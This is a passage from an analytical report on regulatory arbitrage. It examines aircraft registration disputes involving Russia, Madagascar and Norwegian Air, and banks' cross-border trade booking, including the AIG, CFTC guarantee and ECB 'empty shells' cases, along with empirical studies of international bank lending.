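A transfer also depends on the receiving authority being competent and sharing what it knows. Handing duties to a careless authority puts the paperwork in order without making the aircraft safer. If relations between the two states break down, the state of registry may no longer know the condition of aircraft that carry its marks.

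### Bermudian and Irish aircraft in Russia

Relations between Russia and the registers of its leased fleet broke down in this way in March 2022. Russian airlines were then flying more than 500 foreign-owned aircraft, registered mainly in Ireland and the British territory of Bermuda, according to *Unlawful Seizure*, Ormsbee's (2023) essay for the Canadian Bar Association. The arrangement fell mostly into ICAO's fiscal group. Lessors and their lenders wanted a register that would release an aircraft promptly if the airline stopped paying, and foreign registration gave the airlines tax and customs advantages. Neither motive depended on escaping safety inspectors. The aircraft stayed in Russia with Russian crews, and only their legal nationality was foreign.

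Bermuda had an Article 83 bis agreement with Russia covering these aircraft. Russia supervised the airlines as the State of the Operator, and the agreement gave it further duties that would otherwise have been Bermuda's. Bermuda still controlled the airworthiness certificates, but it relied on inspectors, airlines and maintenance firms in or near Russia for information about aircraft it seldom saw.

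After the invasion of Ukraine in February, the European Union gave lessors until 28 March to end their Russian leases, and sanctions cut off parts and technical support. On 12 March Bermuda's civil aviation authority provisionally suspended the certificates of all the aircraft under its agreement with Russia, saying it could no longer be confident they were airworthy. Ormsbee describes the Irish and Bermudian measures as revocations and dates them to 14 March, but gives the same reason, that the authorities could not reach the aircraft to ensure proper oversight. Without a valid certificate, an aircraft cannot lawfully make an international flight.

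Also on 14 March, Russia enacted a law that let its airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register without the owners' consent. Foreign authorities had not deregistered the aircraft, so each now had two claimed nationalities. By September 2023 Russia had re-registered more than 350, which did not require moving any of them. Ordinary re-registration lets an owner choose a less strict regulator, but here the operator's own state took control of the registration and kept the owner from recovering the aircraft.

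Russia has two possible defences. Article 19 of the convention provides that a transfer of registration follows a state's own laws, so Russia could argue that it had transferred the registration rather than created a second one. It could also cite *Air One Helicopters*, in which an American appeals court allowed a helicopter onto the US register while it was still on Spain's. Ormsbee considers both arguments weak. In that case, the company whose lien blocked the helicopter's release from the Spanish register had ceased to exist and the debt had been paid, and later courts have not followed the decision. The Article 19 argument conflicts with practice, because registers accept a foreign aircraft only after the previous state confirms that it has removed the aircraft from its own register. If one state could override another's registration by making a new entry, Article 18 would have little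 effect.

Article 89 relaxes the convention's duties in war or a declared national emergency, but Russia denied that it was at war and declared no emergency. Russia's critics have a harder time objecting to domestic flights, because the convention governs international aviation. It largely did not cover an aircraft with disputed papers that flew only between Moscow and Novosibirsk. According to Ormsbee, this changed when Aeroflot flew one of its leased aircraft to Sri Lanka.

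ICAO responded on 15 June 2022 by confirming a "significant safety concern" about Russia. It makes this finding when a state lets airlines or aircraft operate without meeting the minimum international requirements, creating an immediate risk. ICAO's *Condemnation of Russian Federation* (2023) records that a week later its Council considered a complaint from 19 of its member states, which cited breaches of the articles on dual registration, transfer, aircraft documents and airworthiness certificates. The Council told Russia to cease the infractions immediately. AviTrader's *ICAO calls on Russian Federation to cease dual registration of its aircraft* reported that if Russia did not, the Secretary General would notify all parties to the convention, and the matter would also go to the full Assembly that autumn. Russia then lost its seat on the Council.

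None of this grounded an aircraft, because ICAO can publish a breach and censure the state but cannot remove an aircraft from a national register. Ormsbee proposes that Ireland and Bermuda start the dispute procedure in Article 84, under which the Council can give a binding ruling on what the convention means. A ruling would clarify the law, but the aircraft would still be in a country that had already ignored the Council once.

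Other states had more effect because Russian airlines wanted to fly there. Turkey and China refused entry to aircraft with double registration, although neither had joined the Western sanctions. Their refusal is the best evidence that the rule against two nationalities still influences states even without sanctions. It also limited Russia's gains, since its airlines kept the aircraft but could fly them freely only at home and to friendly destinations. Lessors could try to seize any of their aircraft they found at a cooperative foreign airport.

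Ormsbee puts the total exposure for the foreign-leased fleet at 13.5 billion Canadian dollars. Most of the argument over who should bear it concerned two kinds of insurance. All-risks cover pays for loss from almost any cause not on a list of exclusions. War-risks cover pays for loss from excluded causes such as government seizure, often up to a lower limit. Insurers also disputed whether the lessors had lost anything, since the aircraft still existed and might be returned.

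In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled in favour of AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, and five other lessors. The judge held that they had lost their aircraft on 10 March 2022, when a Russian government order banned the aircraft's export, because by then it was more likely than not that the lessors would never get them back. A government had caused the loss, so the war-risks insurers had to pay. AerCap won a little over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought under its all-risks cover. The export ban came before both Bermuda's suspension and Russia's registration law, so in law the lessors had already lost the aircraft when the second registration took place.

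Some lessors settled with the Russian side. AerCap announced in September 2023 that it had received $645 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines leased to Aeroflot and its subsidiary Rossiya. Such a settlement can also correct the Irish or Bermudian register, because a lessor that has been paid has no reason to oppose the aircraft's removal from it. Owners and insurers who have not settled still bear the cost.

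The Russian case complicates ICAO's advice to transfer more duties to the State of the Operator. If Bermuda had also transferred responsibility for the airworthiness certificates, it would have had to end or suspend the agreement before it could withdraw them. Keeping that responsibility gave it a quick way to warn other states, but also left it responsible for aircraft it rarely saw. The Russian fleet was also an unusually hard test. Bermuda was an established register with a formal agreement, and it acted within weeks of the invasion.

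### Five Boeing 777s on Madagascar's register

Madagascar's problem began when it admitted five Boeing 777-200ERs to its register. The aircraft had belonged to Singapore Airlines, and a Thai subsidiary flew them until the pandemic. ch-aviation, an aviation news and data service, reported that a Florida company bought them between September 2023 and February 2024 and put them on the American register. They were then stored at Lanzhou in China. By late March 2024 they had left the American register for export to Hong Kong, and it is unclear who owned them or where they were registered over the following months.

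In November 2024, UDAAN Aviation asked the regulator, Aviation Civile de Madagascar, to provisionally register five Boeing 777s. According to the regulator's account in allAfrica's *33 prévenus devant la justice dans l'affaire des cinq Boeing 777* (2026), the company wanted to operate them commercially in Madagascar. The regulator granted three-month provisional registrations on 17 January 2025, and later said their only purpose was to let the aircraft fly to Kenya for maintenance.

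The regulator has pointed to two safeguards, the time limit and the single permitted purpose, but both were conditions on paper. The aircraft were still in Lanzhou while the registrations were valid and never entered Madagascar, so nobody could have inspected them there. The regulator could have sent someone to China or asked the Chinese authority to inspect them, but physical condition was hardly the main risk with aircraft in storage. It was more important to know who owned the applicant, who had paid for five wide-body jets, and whether the applicant could run an airline.

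ch-aviation linked UDAAN to a limited company registered in Madagascar in June 2023, whose stated business included air transport, aircraft maintenance, exporting spices and selling tractors. ICAO's 2005 study had already described similar applicants, companies with "only a corporate skeleton" that had asked some states for operator certificates and planned to hire foreign firms for the aircraft, the crews and most of the work. A provisional registration requires less of an applicant than an operator certificate, because the company doesn't yet have to show that it can fly passengers safely.

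None of the aircraft had reached Kenya when their registrations expired in April. The regulator's statements give the expiry date as 12 April in one ch-aviation report and 17 April in the other. The later date fits a three-month registration starting on 17 January. Either way, the aircraft had no valid Malagasy registration when they flew from Cambodia to Iran on 15 July. Iran's civil aviation authority confirmed that they had arrived and would join the Iranian register, and said the transaction was legal.

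Newsaero's *Five Boeing 777s Transferred to Iran* (2025) reported that on 25 July the regulator announced a criminal complaint against UDAAN for forging documents and using them. The regulator alleged that someone had changed the expiry date on the certificates to 12 July. If the reported dates are right, even the altered certificates had expired before the flight on 15 July. Nation's *How Kenya got caught up in Iran smuggled planes scandal* adds that Cambodia's authority noticed the alterations, but that the aircraft left before the Malagasy government could act. If so, a foreign inspection of documents found the fault, as Article 16 intends, but nobody acted on it in time.

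Forgery explains how people used the documents after April but not why the regulator issued them in January. The regulator has had new managers since a military coup removed President Andry Rajoelina in October 2025, and it has joined the case as an injured party. Its lawyer, Maromanana Aliarivelo, told a reporter at the October 2026 hearing that the previous head must have known, and that the decision had come from "very high" up. The regulator now has an interest in blaming its former managers, just as the old government had an interest in blaming the applicant, and no court has decided between the two accounts.

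Rajoelina dismissed the transport minister, Valéry Ramonjavelo, on 29 July 2025 in a decree that gave no reason. A Malagasy newspaper, citing sources close to the government, reported that Ramonjavelo had approved the registrations without consulting the president or the prime minister. On 23 August a court placed 22 people in pre-trial detention, including senior officials of the regulator and Indian nationals linked to UDAAN, according to ch-aviation's *Madagascar detains 22 people in B777 Iran scandal*. Nine more suspects were at large. The charges included corruption, forgery, money laundering and endangering state security. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation assisted the inquiry.

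The case has since grown but has not reached a verdict. In September 2026, when the trial was due to open, the court postponed it to 27 October and provisionally released six defendants (Mandimbisoa R. (2026), *Le procès de l'affaire Boeing 777 reporté*). At the October hearing, prosecutors said another 13 of the regulator's staff might have been involved, which could raise the number of defendants from 38 to 51 (Mandimbisoa R. (2026), *Affaire des Boeing 777*). In November the court postponed the trial without setting a new date and returned the file to an investigating judge. The reasons included a forensic report by American experts and new complaints from the regulator (allAfrica (2026), *Affaire des Boeing 777*). The judge will also decide whether the case belongs in a higher criminal court.

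It is clearer who uses the aircraft now than how they got there. In the summer of 2025, the press speculated that they were meant for Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions since 2011. An aviation database now lists all five with Mahan, and in April 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two of them by name, according to New Vision's *How five Boeing 777s linked Madagascar's power elite to Iran* (2026), an AFP report. The report also describes an indictment in which one defendant says that Mamy Ravatomanga, a businessman close to Rajoelina, received five million euros. Ravatomanga, who is in custody in Mauritius, denies wrongdoing. His lawyers point to inconsistent versions of the claim and say that nobody has shown them the photographs prosecutors cite of a meeting with Mahan's chief executive.

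Reform of the register has been less visible than arrests. In September 2026 Madagascar began requiring the personal signature of the president or the prime minister for every private jet flight. allAfrica's *Le pays durcit les règles sur les vols privés après plusieurs scandales* (2026) links that decision mainly to the smuggling of gold and other natural resources. The signature rule would not have stopped the five Boeings, which never flew to or from Madagascar. A rule aimed at this case would require the regulator to verify an applicant's owners and finances before registering an aircraft, and to follow up when a provisional registration lapses.

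The regulator's present head, Alban Rakotoarisoa, fears that ICAO will issue a significant safety concern, the finding it made against Russia, if the prosecution goes wrong. He said the whole country would suffer for it. Such a finding can lead foreign authorities to examine every airline the state certifies more closely, including those not involved in the scandal. As with the sanctioned tankers, the threat of exclusion mattered much less to whoever wanted the aircraft in Iran, because sanctions had already closed many markets to Mahan.

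### Norwegian Air International's Irish licence

Airlines sometimes choose a foreign authority whose safety record nobody seriously questions. Norwegian Air Shuttle, a low-cost airline, said in April 2013 that it was considering Irish registration for a long-haul aircraft. The transport workers' federation said the aim was to get around Norwegian laws that prevented the airline from hiring cheaper Asian cabin crew. In February 2014 the Irish authorities gave a new subsidiary, Norwegian Air International, an air operator certificate and an operating licence.

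Ireland became the State of the Operator as well as a State of Registry, so this case lacked the split oversight behind the other two. The subsidiary put its management and mandatory regulatory functions in Dublin, where inspectors could reach them. Norway and Ireland both apply the European Union's aviation safety rules, and the pilots on the Asian routes had European licences. The saving therefore came mainly from labour. The airline hired its Asian-route pilots through an agency in Singapore and based crew in Bangkok. The federation cited an index of gross wages (New York = 100) in which Oslo was at 119.1 and Bangkok at 14.6, about an eighth of Oslo's level.

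The federation says the airline also lobbied the Norwegian government to change its immigration laws, using the threat of moving more aircraft abroad. The airline could leave without losing its market because the Irish licence made its subsidiary an EU airline, which could apply to fly between any EU country and the United States under the transatlantic open-skies agreement. In the decision rule used earlier, the lost revenue L was close to zero, and the licence could bring in new sales.

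The Air Line Pilots Association, the American labour federation AFL-CIO and the Norwegian union Parat asked the US Department of Transportation to refuse the subsidiary a permit to fly to the United States. They argued that the subsidiary undermined workers' rights and used the agreement in a way its drafters had not intended. Parat also argued that worse conditions could endanger flights, and tired crews do make more mistakes. But European limits on flying hours and rest apply to any airline with a European operator certificate, wherever it recruits, so the safety argument, unlike the complaint about pay, depended on poor enforcement in Ireland.

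The department granted the permit in December 2016. It concluded that the open-skies agreement's article on labour standards was not grounds for rejecting an otherwise qualified applicant. Foreign authorities can exclude an airline on safety grounds because there is a shared safety standard to judge it by. The unions had no comparable standard for wages, so they could not keep the airline out even if their complaint had merit.

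## Banks that book trades in another country

A large bank is a group of separate companies, and it books each trade by recording it on the accounts of one of them. In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a variable rate. A salesperson in Paris can agree a swap with a French manufacturer, a trader in London can set the price, and the bank can book the contract in a Frankfurt subsidiary. The Frankfurt company then owes the payments and holds the capital against the trade, even if none of its employees took part. The bank could book the same trade in London or New York without moving any staff.

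Whether this gets the bank a lighter rule depends on what the rule is tied to.

| The rule depends on | Example | What a bank must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The booking entity | Capital and liquidity requirements for a subsidiary | Book the trade in another subsidiary |
| Where the staff work | US advice of 2013 on swaps arranged by people in the United States | Move the staff |
| Where the client is | EU limits on serving EU clients from outside | Give up the client |
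| A parent's guarantee | US guidance of 2013 on foreign affiliates | Delete the guarantee from the contract |

For a bank trying to avoid a rule, only losing clients is more expensive than moving staff, so a rule that depends on where staff work should be hard to avoid. But the American one barely operated. In 2013 staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, advised that a foreign dealer regularly using people in the United States to arrange, negotiate or execute swaps would generally have to follow US transaction rules, even when the other party was also foreign. Foreign dealers, including foreign subsidiaries of American banks, replied that the risk was mostly in their home countries and warned that they might take the business out of the United States. CFTC staff suspended the advice shortly afterwards, and the commission abandoned the idea in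 2020, as one of its members recounts in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (Berkovitz, 2020). Unlike in the UBS case, the threat came before the concession. The dealers also had a reasonable legal argument, so the threat may not have been what persuaded the regulator.

### How a back-to-back trade works

Banks often want to trade with clients through a company in one country and manage the risk in another. They do this with a back-to-back trade, in which the company that deals with the client passes the risk to an affiliate through a second, matching contract.

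Suppose a German company agrees to pay a bank's Frankfurt subsidiary a fixed 3% on €100 million for ten years and to receive a variable rate. The bank's euro swap traders work in London, so the subsidiary signs a mirror-image swap with the London affiliate, paying it 3% and receiving the variable rate. The subsidiary passes each side's payments to the other and usually keeps a small fee.

If market rates then rise to 4%, the client pays €1 million a year less than it would on a new swap. Over ten years, that saving is worth about €8 million today. Frankfurt loses that amount on its contract with the client and gains it on its contract with London, so its accounts hardly change. The London traders bear the loss, which they can hedge or set against other trades.

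The arrangement works only while the London affiliate is solvent. If the affiliate fails, the Frankfurt subsidiary still owes the client a swap worth €8 million, and its matching claim is on an insolvent company. Collateral may cover most of the €8 million, but the subsidiary must also replace the hedge, probably in a turbulent market, and the people who know how to do that worked for the affiliate. The subsidiary had almost no market risk on paper because it relied on its own group to take that risk.

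### AIG Financial Products

AIG, an American insurance group, shows how much risk can build up in an affiliate abroad. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products ran its credit derivatives business from London and owned a bank in Paris, Banque AIG, through which it dealt with many European banks. The subsidiary built a derivatives portfolio with a face value of $2.7 trillion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), which summarises the findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis. The face value is far more than AIG could have lost on the contracts.

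AIG's credit default swaps brought it down. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named loan or bond defaults. Buyers trusted AIG Financial Products because its parent had a very high credit rating. Most of the early customers were European banks, many of which wanted relief from capital rules more than protection from default.

The Basel capital agreement of 1988 required a bank to hold capital worth 8% of an ordinary corporate loan, or €8 million on a loan of €100 million. If a bank in another developed country guaranteed the loan, regulators counted only 20% of the loan's value, and the requirement fell to €1.6 million. Protection from Banque AIG could qualify for this treatment. A European bank could then pay a fee to release €6.4 million of capital for every €100 million covered, while keeping the loan and the customer. AIG's annual report for 2007 listed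 swaps with a face value of $527 billion on the safest layers of credit portfolios, including $379 billion written to provide capital relief to banks, mainly in Europe.

Capital relief is reasonable if the seller of the protection can pay. The commission concluded that AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves against the swaps if American states had been able to regulate them as insurance, but federal deregulation barred the states from doing so. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the commission also found that AIG's success in setting up the unit in London and choosing a weak American regulator contributed to its failure. That regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, oversaw savings banks, or thrifts. It supervised the whole AIG group because AIG owned a thrift, which had assets of only $1.1 billion.

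The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) contested the criticism in its testimony on AIG's collapse, pointing out that AIG Financial Products was operating long before the agency became the group's supervisor in 2000. It had also argued that its oversight was limited because credit derivatives were unregulated, according to *Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms* in the trade magazine Risk. The dates make it unlikely that AIG opened in London with this regulator in mind, but they don't explain why no authority made the group set aside money for what it had promised in the eight years after 2000.

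AIG's problems also went beyond its London business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reproduces an analysis from August 2008 that listed six concerns about the company. The first was large investment losses, mainly from lending out securities, a business that involved AIG's American insurance companies. Stricter rules on foreign booking would not have prevented those losses. Two other concerns were the losses and collateral demands on the swaps, and the prospect that a credit downgrade would trigger more such demands.

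The American government committed $182 billion to rescuing AIG and later recovered the money. If AIG had failed, the European banks would have lost their swaps, and their capital requirement on the covered loans would have risen from 1.6% back towards 8% during a crisis, when new capital was hardest to raise. Each bank had met its own rule, but together they had come to depend on one company that had too little capital.

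### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required dealers to report their swaps and trade the most common ones on open electronic platforms. The act covered activity abroad only if it had a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, had helped draft that condition. He had been a Treasury official in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a Connecticut hedge fund, collapsed with $1.2 trillion of swaps booked to a post office box in the Cayman Islands.

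In its July 2013 guidance, the CFTC used the parent's guarantee to decide which foreign affiliates were covered. If a US parent promised to pay when its London affiliate could not, the parent bore the risk, so the affiliate had to follow many of the same rules as an American dealer. The test looked comprehensive because nearly every swap had such a guarantee at the time, but the parties could remove the guarantee from the contract. Levinson (2015) reports in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation, that a former bank official recalled Edward Rosen, a lawyer for a group of 13 banks, asking on a call in 2012 what would happen if the banks just stopped guaranteeing the trades. Rosen said the idea came up only after the CFTC had issued its final guidance.

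Levinson and Berkovitz give different accounts of what that guidance meant by a guarantee. Levinson reports that the banks relied on a footnote limiting the term to explicit promises of support. Berkovitz quotes a broader passage, under which the substance of an arrangement matters more than its form, but even that passage refers to "formal arrangements" that support the affiliate. Under either reading, a bank's London subsidiary could avoid counting as guaranteed even if everyone expected the bank to rescue it, because an expectation is neither an explicit promise nor a formal arrangement.

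The banks acted quickly. Madigan reported in *100% not guaranteed* that one large bank had removed the guarantees between its London affiliate and about 20 foreign dealers. A derivatives lawyer estimated that the five biggest US banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. Bank of America told clients that it would book all swaps in euros and sterling through its London affiliate from 25 November 2014, although a spokesman said the bank did not force anyone to move.

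Levinson cites figures from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body, showing that US banks' monthly trading of euro interest rate swaps with other dealers fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. The banks were trading as actively as before, but their London affiliates no longer had a guarantee linking them to the United States, so the data counted them as European. The drop reflected a change of legal label, much like a ship changing its flag, although the banks also transferred some trades from American entities to London.

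Under the decision rule used earlier, the banks had strong reasons to do this. The cost of moving, K, was little more than the cost of redrafting contracts. The banks also said they would lose business if they stayed under the American rules, because European trading platforms were shutting them out to avoid CFTC jurisdiction and international clients were threatening to go to foreign banks. If so, L was negative, and removing the guarantee both protected revenue and reduced compliance costs.

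The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a banking lobby, argued in a private memo to its members that removing guarantees serves the public interest. It reasoned that a parent that has guaranteed nothing need not pay if its foreign affiliate fails, which reduces the risk to the American financial system. Better Markets (2014), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, replied that the parent remains liable in practice, as banks' behaviour in 2008 had shown.

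A client who believed that the parent would abandon its foreign affiliate should have demanded better terms, because the promise it was buying had become riskier. Investors told Levinson that the premiums barely changed. This suggests that clients still expected the parent to pay, in which case the risk had stayed in the United States. The evidence is not conclusive, because some clients had little power to bargain. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank, according to the fund's lawyer. No crisis has yet forced a large American bank to choose between rescuing such an affiliate and abandoning it.

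The CFTC responded slowly and later reversed course. In July 2014 it wrote to the five banks for information, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. The following June, Gensler's successor, Timothy Massad, proposed to cover affiliates without guarantees if their results were included in the US parent's consolidated (group-wide) accounts. But the proposal applied only to margin, the collateral that the parties to a swap post, and only to swaps that did not go through a central clearing house. Risk's *Double standards* noted that the affiliates would still escape the rules in all other respects. The CFTC proposed a broader rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020, as Latham & Watkins' *What to Know About the New CFTC Cross-Border Swaps Regime* (2021) explains.

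The commission's July 2020 rule defined a guarantee more narrowly, as a right of recourse against the guarantor. It also dropped the 2013 provisions on "affiliate conduits", foreign companies that trade with foreign clients and pass the risk to a US affiliate through back-to-back trades. A new category, the "significant risk subsidiary", was meant to cover large foreign affiliates that put the US financial system at risk. However, it excluded those already supervised by the Federal Reserve or by a foreign regulator with comparable capital and margin rules, and the commission expected "few, if any" companies to qualify. Berkovitz added that a bank whose subsidiary neared the size limit could set up another one.

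The majority argued that banking supervisors already watched these affiliates and that the narrower definition was easier to apply. The second claim is weak, since banks had worked with the broader definition for seven years. They also had little urgency to review old contracts. DLA Piper's *CFTC final cross-border rule replaces cross-border guidance* (2020) told clients that they could rely on existing statements about guarantees until the end of 2027. Berkovitz also cited data on swaps that US banks booked with each other through foreign subsidiaries, a practice that could let two New York banks record a trade in London. In a recent year, several US banks had booked more than 10% of their swaps with other US banks this way, and some had booked close to 50%.

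### Trading desks after Brexit

The difficulty for the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's large banks, was that trades were booked in its territory but managed from elsewhere. Until the end of 2020, a bank in London could serve clients anywhere in the EU under its British licence. Brexit ended that right, and several international banks set up or enlarged subsidiaries in the euro area to keep their clients. Many of the traders stayed in London. Relocate Magazine's *ECB set to force more relocations from UK* quotes a Bloomberg report that banks were reluctant to leave London's deep markets and skilled staff, and had moved only a fraction of the jobs and assets that some forecasters had expected.

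Like Bermuda with its aircraft in Russia, the ECB was legally responsible for something that people in another country controlled. It had warned banks in 2018 that it would not accept "empty shells", companies that book trades but depend on a foreign parent to manage them. In the spring of 2020 it began checking their trading desks one by one. IFR's *ECB targets 56 trading desks in "empty shells" clampdown* names the banks under scrutiny as JP Morgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Barclays, HSBC and UBS. The ECB had dealt with one of the eight before the review started.

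The ECB examined 264 desks at the other seven banks. *The desks mapping review* (Enria, 2022), by the then chair of the ECB's supervisory board, reported that about 70% booked their trades back to back. Another 20% or so were split desks, in which a smaller copy of the main foreign desk manages the risk that arises in the euro area. The ECB then identified 56 desks as important enough to need action, based on their risk, trading income, volume and number of trades. These were about a fifth of the desks but had 46% of the risk-weighted assets, the measure of exposure used to set capital requirements. The ECB later put that share at about 40%.

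Enria listed what the ECB could demand for these desks:

- a head of desk inside the euro-area company, with pay tied to that company's results
- enough traders, of sufficient seniority, and the systems to manage risk locally
- proper controls on trades that staff book remotely with affiliates
- limited reliance on hedges from within the group

According to the ECB's *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023), 14 of the 56 desks would have to run entirely from within the EU, and the rest would need much stronger local teams. The ECB expected the number of senior traders to rise by 132, to a total of 306, which is a small increase for seven large international banks. It gave the banks up to 18 months to comply after its final decisions. The ECB said it had no target for moving business. It obtained enough local staff to manage the risk if the parent could not.

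The ECB also looked for a way to make back-to-back trades less attractive. Banks must limit their exposure to any single counterparty but can apply to exclude affiliates. Risk's article *ECB tightens grip on back-to-back booking models* reported a proposal that would let the ECB refuse such applications. The limit would then cap how much risk a subsidiary could pass to London.

By 2025 the reorganisation was nearly finished. The ECB (2026) reported that it supervised 14 subsidiaries of non-EU banks, with €1.9 trillion in assets and a trading book of €815 billion, up from €780 billion a year earlier. It had shifted its attention from preventing empty shells to the risks specific to each bank, though it was still monitoring the plans for individual desks. A back-to-back trade also adds to a subsidiary's books, so the larger trading book does not prove that the banks manage more risk locally.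 The number of traders and the controls on each desk would be better evidence. From 11 January 2027, EU law will require non-EU banking groups to have a physical presence in the Union to take deposits, lend or give guarantees there. The ECB expects this to bring in materially more assets.

### When central booking saves capital

Banks make a serious case that managing trades in one place pools risk and saves capital. Suppose clients in Frankfurt want to pay a fixed rate on €100 million of swaps and clients in London want to receive one on €80 million. A single trading book can offset the two, leaving only €20 million to hedge. Two separate books would have to hedge €100 million and €80 million. If regulators required capital of 5% on the unhedged amount (an invented figure), the single book would need €1 million and the two separate books €9 million in total. With a single book, the bank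 would also buy fewer hedges from outsiders.

The saving is real when the positions offset each other, the contracts allow the bank to net them, and every company in the group can pay the others. The last condition fails in a crisis. Enria warned that authorities in different countries may then have diverging interests and keep money within their borders, so a gain in London may not be available to cover a loss in Frankfurt. Pooling also removes less risk than the example suggests, because the Frankfurt company still bears the risk that its client or its London affiliate won't pay.

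The argument for a central desk is strongest for products that trade in one worldwide market or need rare expertise. Enria accepted that a central desk might manage some foreign exchange risk more efficiently, and that complex products might justify one. The argument is weaker for euro government bonds and euro swaps, because much of the business comes from the euro area and a local desk can find offsetting trades nearby. The banks' plans roughly followed this division. They proposed substantial local trading in euro bonds and swaps. For shares, they mostly proposed split desks, which keep some of the benefit of pooling.

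### Supervising the whole group

An older remedy for foreign booking is consolidated supervision, in which one authority, normally the home regulator, oversees a whole banking group using its combined accounts. The Basel Committee included it in its 1983 agreement on dividing responsibility for international banks, after the collapse of the Luxembourg holding company of Italy's Banco Ambrosiano, which neither country had properly supervised. If a group must hold capital against its trades in both London and New York, moving a trade between the two does not reduce its total requirement.

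AIG had a group supervisor and failed anyway, so group supervision depends on choosing an authority that understands the group's main business and has power over it. Even a good supervisor would leave gaps, because capital rules exist to keep a bank solvent, whereas the American swap rules were also meant to make prices visible and let new dealers compete. A bank can be solvent even if the rest of the market can't see its prices. Berkovitz argued that Congress had required both kinds of regulation because banking supervision alone had failed before 2008. The ECB also has to protect creditors of the euro-area subsidiary, who may have little claim on the rest of the group. It meets regularly with the Federal Reserve and the British supervisor, but noted in its report for 2024 that parent banks' policies do not always fit EU rules.

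Massad's margin proposal used consolidation differently, as the test for whether a trading rule applied. According to Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*, he argued that a foreign affiliate can put its US parent at risk even without an explicit guarantee. This test is much harder to avoid than one based on a guarantee. A bank can quickly remove a guarantee from a contract, but to take a subsidiary out of its consolidated accounts, it would generally have to give up control of the subsidiary and most of the profit from it.

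## What bank data show about moves towards lighter rules

Case studies can mislead because journalists and investigators seldom write about banks that did not move. Economists have looked for a general pattern by examining how banks' activity varies with national rules across many countries.

### Lending across borders

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied banks from 26 countries and their business in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They measured the annual growth of foreign claims, meaning the loans, bonds and other assets that banks hold abroad. The figures assign claims to the bank's home country, so a loan from an American bank's London branch to a British bank counts as American lending to Britain. They exclude positions between offices of the same bank.

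The model includes the distance between two countries, whether they share a language, their income, population and strength of legal institutions, and scores for the banking rules in each country. It also includes a constant for each country and each year, to account for permanent features of a country and for anything that affected all countries in a given year. Banks from strict countries expanded faster abroad, and foreign banks expanded faster in lenient countries.

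A score for limits on banks' activities rates securities, insurance and property business from 1 (unrestricted) to 4 (prohibited) and adds up the ratings, so it runs from 3 to 12. Each extra point in the recipient country was associated with claims growing 0.25 percentage points more slowly. Suppose French banks have $10 billion of claims in a country that scores 12, and the claims grow at the sample average of 2.9% a year, or $290 million in the first year. In an otherwise identical country that scores 3, growth would be 2.25 points faster, adding about $225 million in that year. A more ordinary reform that lowers the score by one point would add about $25 million.

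If the difference lasted ten years, claims in the lenient country would end up a quarter larger. But growth varied widely from year to year and country to country, and the full model, with all its other variables, explained less than a fifth of that variation.

Houston and colleagues also looked at where 301 large banks had subsidiaries in 2008. On average, a bank had one in about 6% of the possible countries. Activity limits that were one standard deviation (about two points) tighter in the home country raised the chance of a bank having a subsidiary in a given country by about 6 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Tighter limits in the host country lowered that chance by 4 points, or by 8 in another version of the model. A fall of 8 points is larger than the 6% average, so these estimates are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size.

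### Why lenders want light rules and strong courts

Some lenient countries attracted banks more than others. Houston and colleagues split the recipient countries by the quality of their institutions and estimated the effect for each half. The table gives the extra annual growth in claims, in percentage points, for each point by which the home country's activity limits exceeded the recipient's.

| Institution in the recipient country | Strong | Weak |
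|---|---|---|
| Property rights | 2.12 | 0.15* |
| Creditor rights | 1.03 | 0.61* |
| Sharing of credit information | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| All three combined | 1.31 | 0.12* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A lender profits from light rules only if it gets its money back. If lighter rules save a bank 1% of a loan's value each year, but slow courts and unenforceable collateral add 2% in expected losses, the bank is better off not lending there. In the decision rule used earlier, weak institutions raise the cost P above the saving S. Strict rules may also reassure lenders that a country's banks are sound, which matters most where lenders have little else to reassure them. The contrast is much smaller for capital rules, at 0.38 points against 0.21, so not every kind of arbitrage requires strong courts.

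This result weakens the simplest race-to-the-bottom argument. A poor country with unreliable courts would gain little foreign lending by loosening its activity limits. Rich countries with good courts have more to gain, and they are the ones whose banks are large enough to cause trouble in other countries.

### Direct loans in place of subsidiaries

*The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (Temesvary, 2015) uses regulatory filings from individual American banks, covering 82 foreign countries from 2003 to 2013. A bank can lend abroad through a local subsidiary, which the host country regulates, or directly from the United States under American rules. The filings record the two separately, so researchers can see how a bank reorganises its business, which they cannot see from national totals.

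American banks were less likely to enter countries with stricter capital or disclosure rules than the United States. The average chance of entry was about 5%, and one extra point on the capital score lowered it by 0.31 percentage points. Banks were more likely to enter countries that restricted banks' activities, but their subsidiaries lent less there and the banks were more likely to leave.

The filings also suggest that banks rerouted their lending. Where the host supervisor's powers were one point greater, direct lending from the United States grew 3.35 percentage points faster a year and lending by subsidiaries grew 1.21 points more slowly. This resembles a change of booking entity, in which a bank serves the same country from a different company. Direct loans also grew 5 to 6 points faster where the host country had stricter capital rules, but Temesvary reports no matching fall in subsidiaries'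 lending, so the evidence for a switch is weaker in that case.

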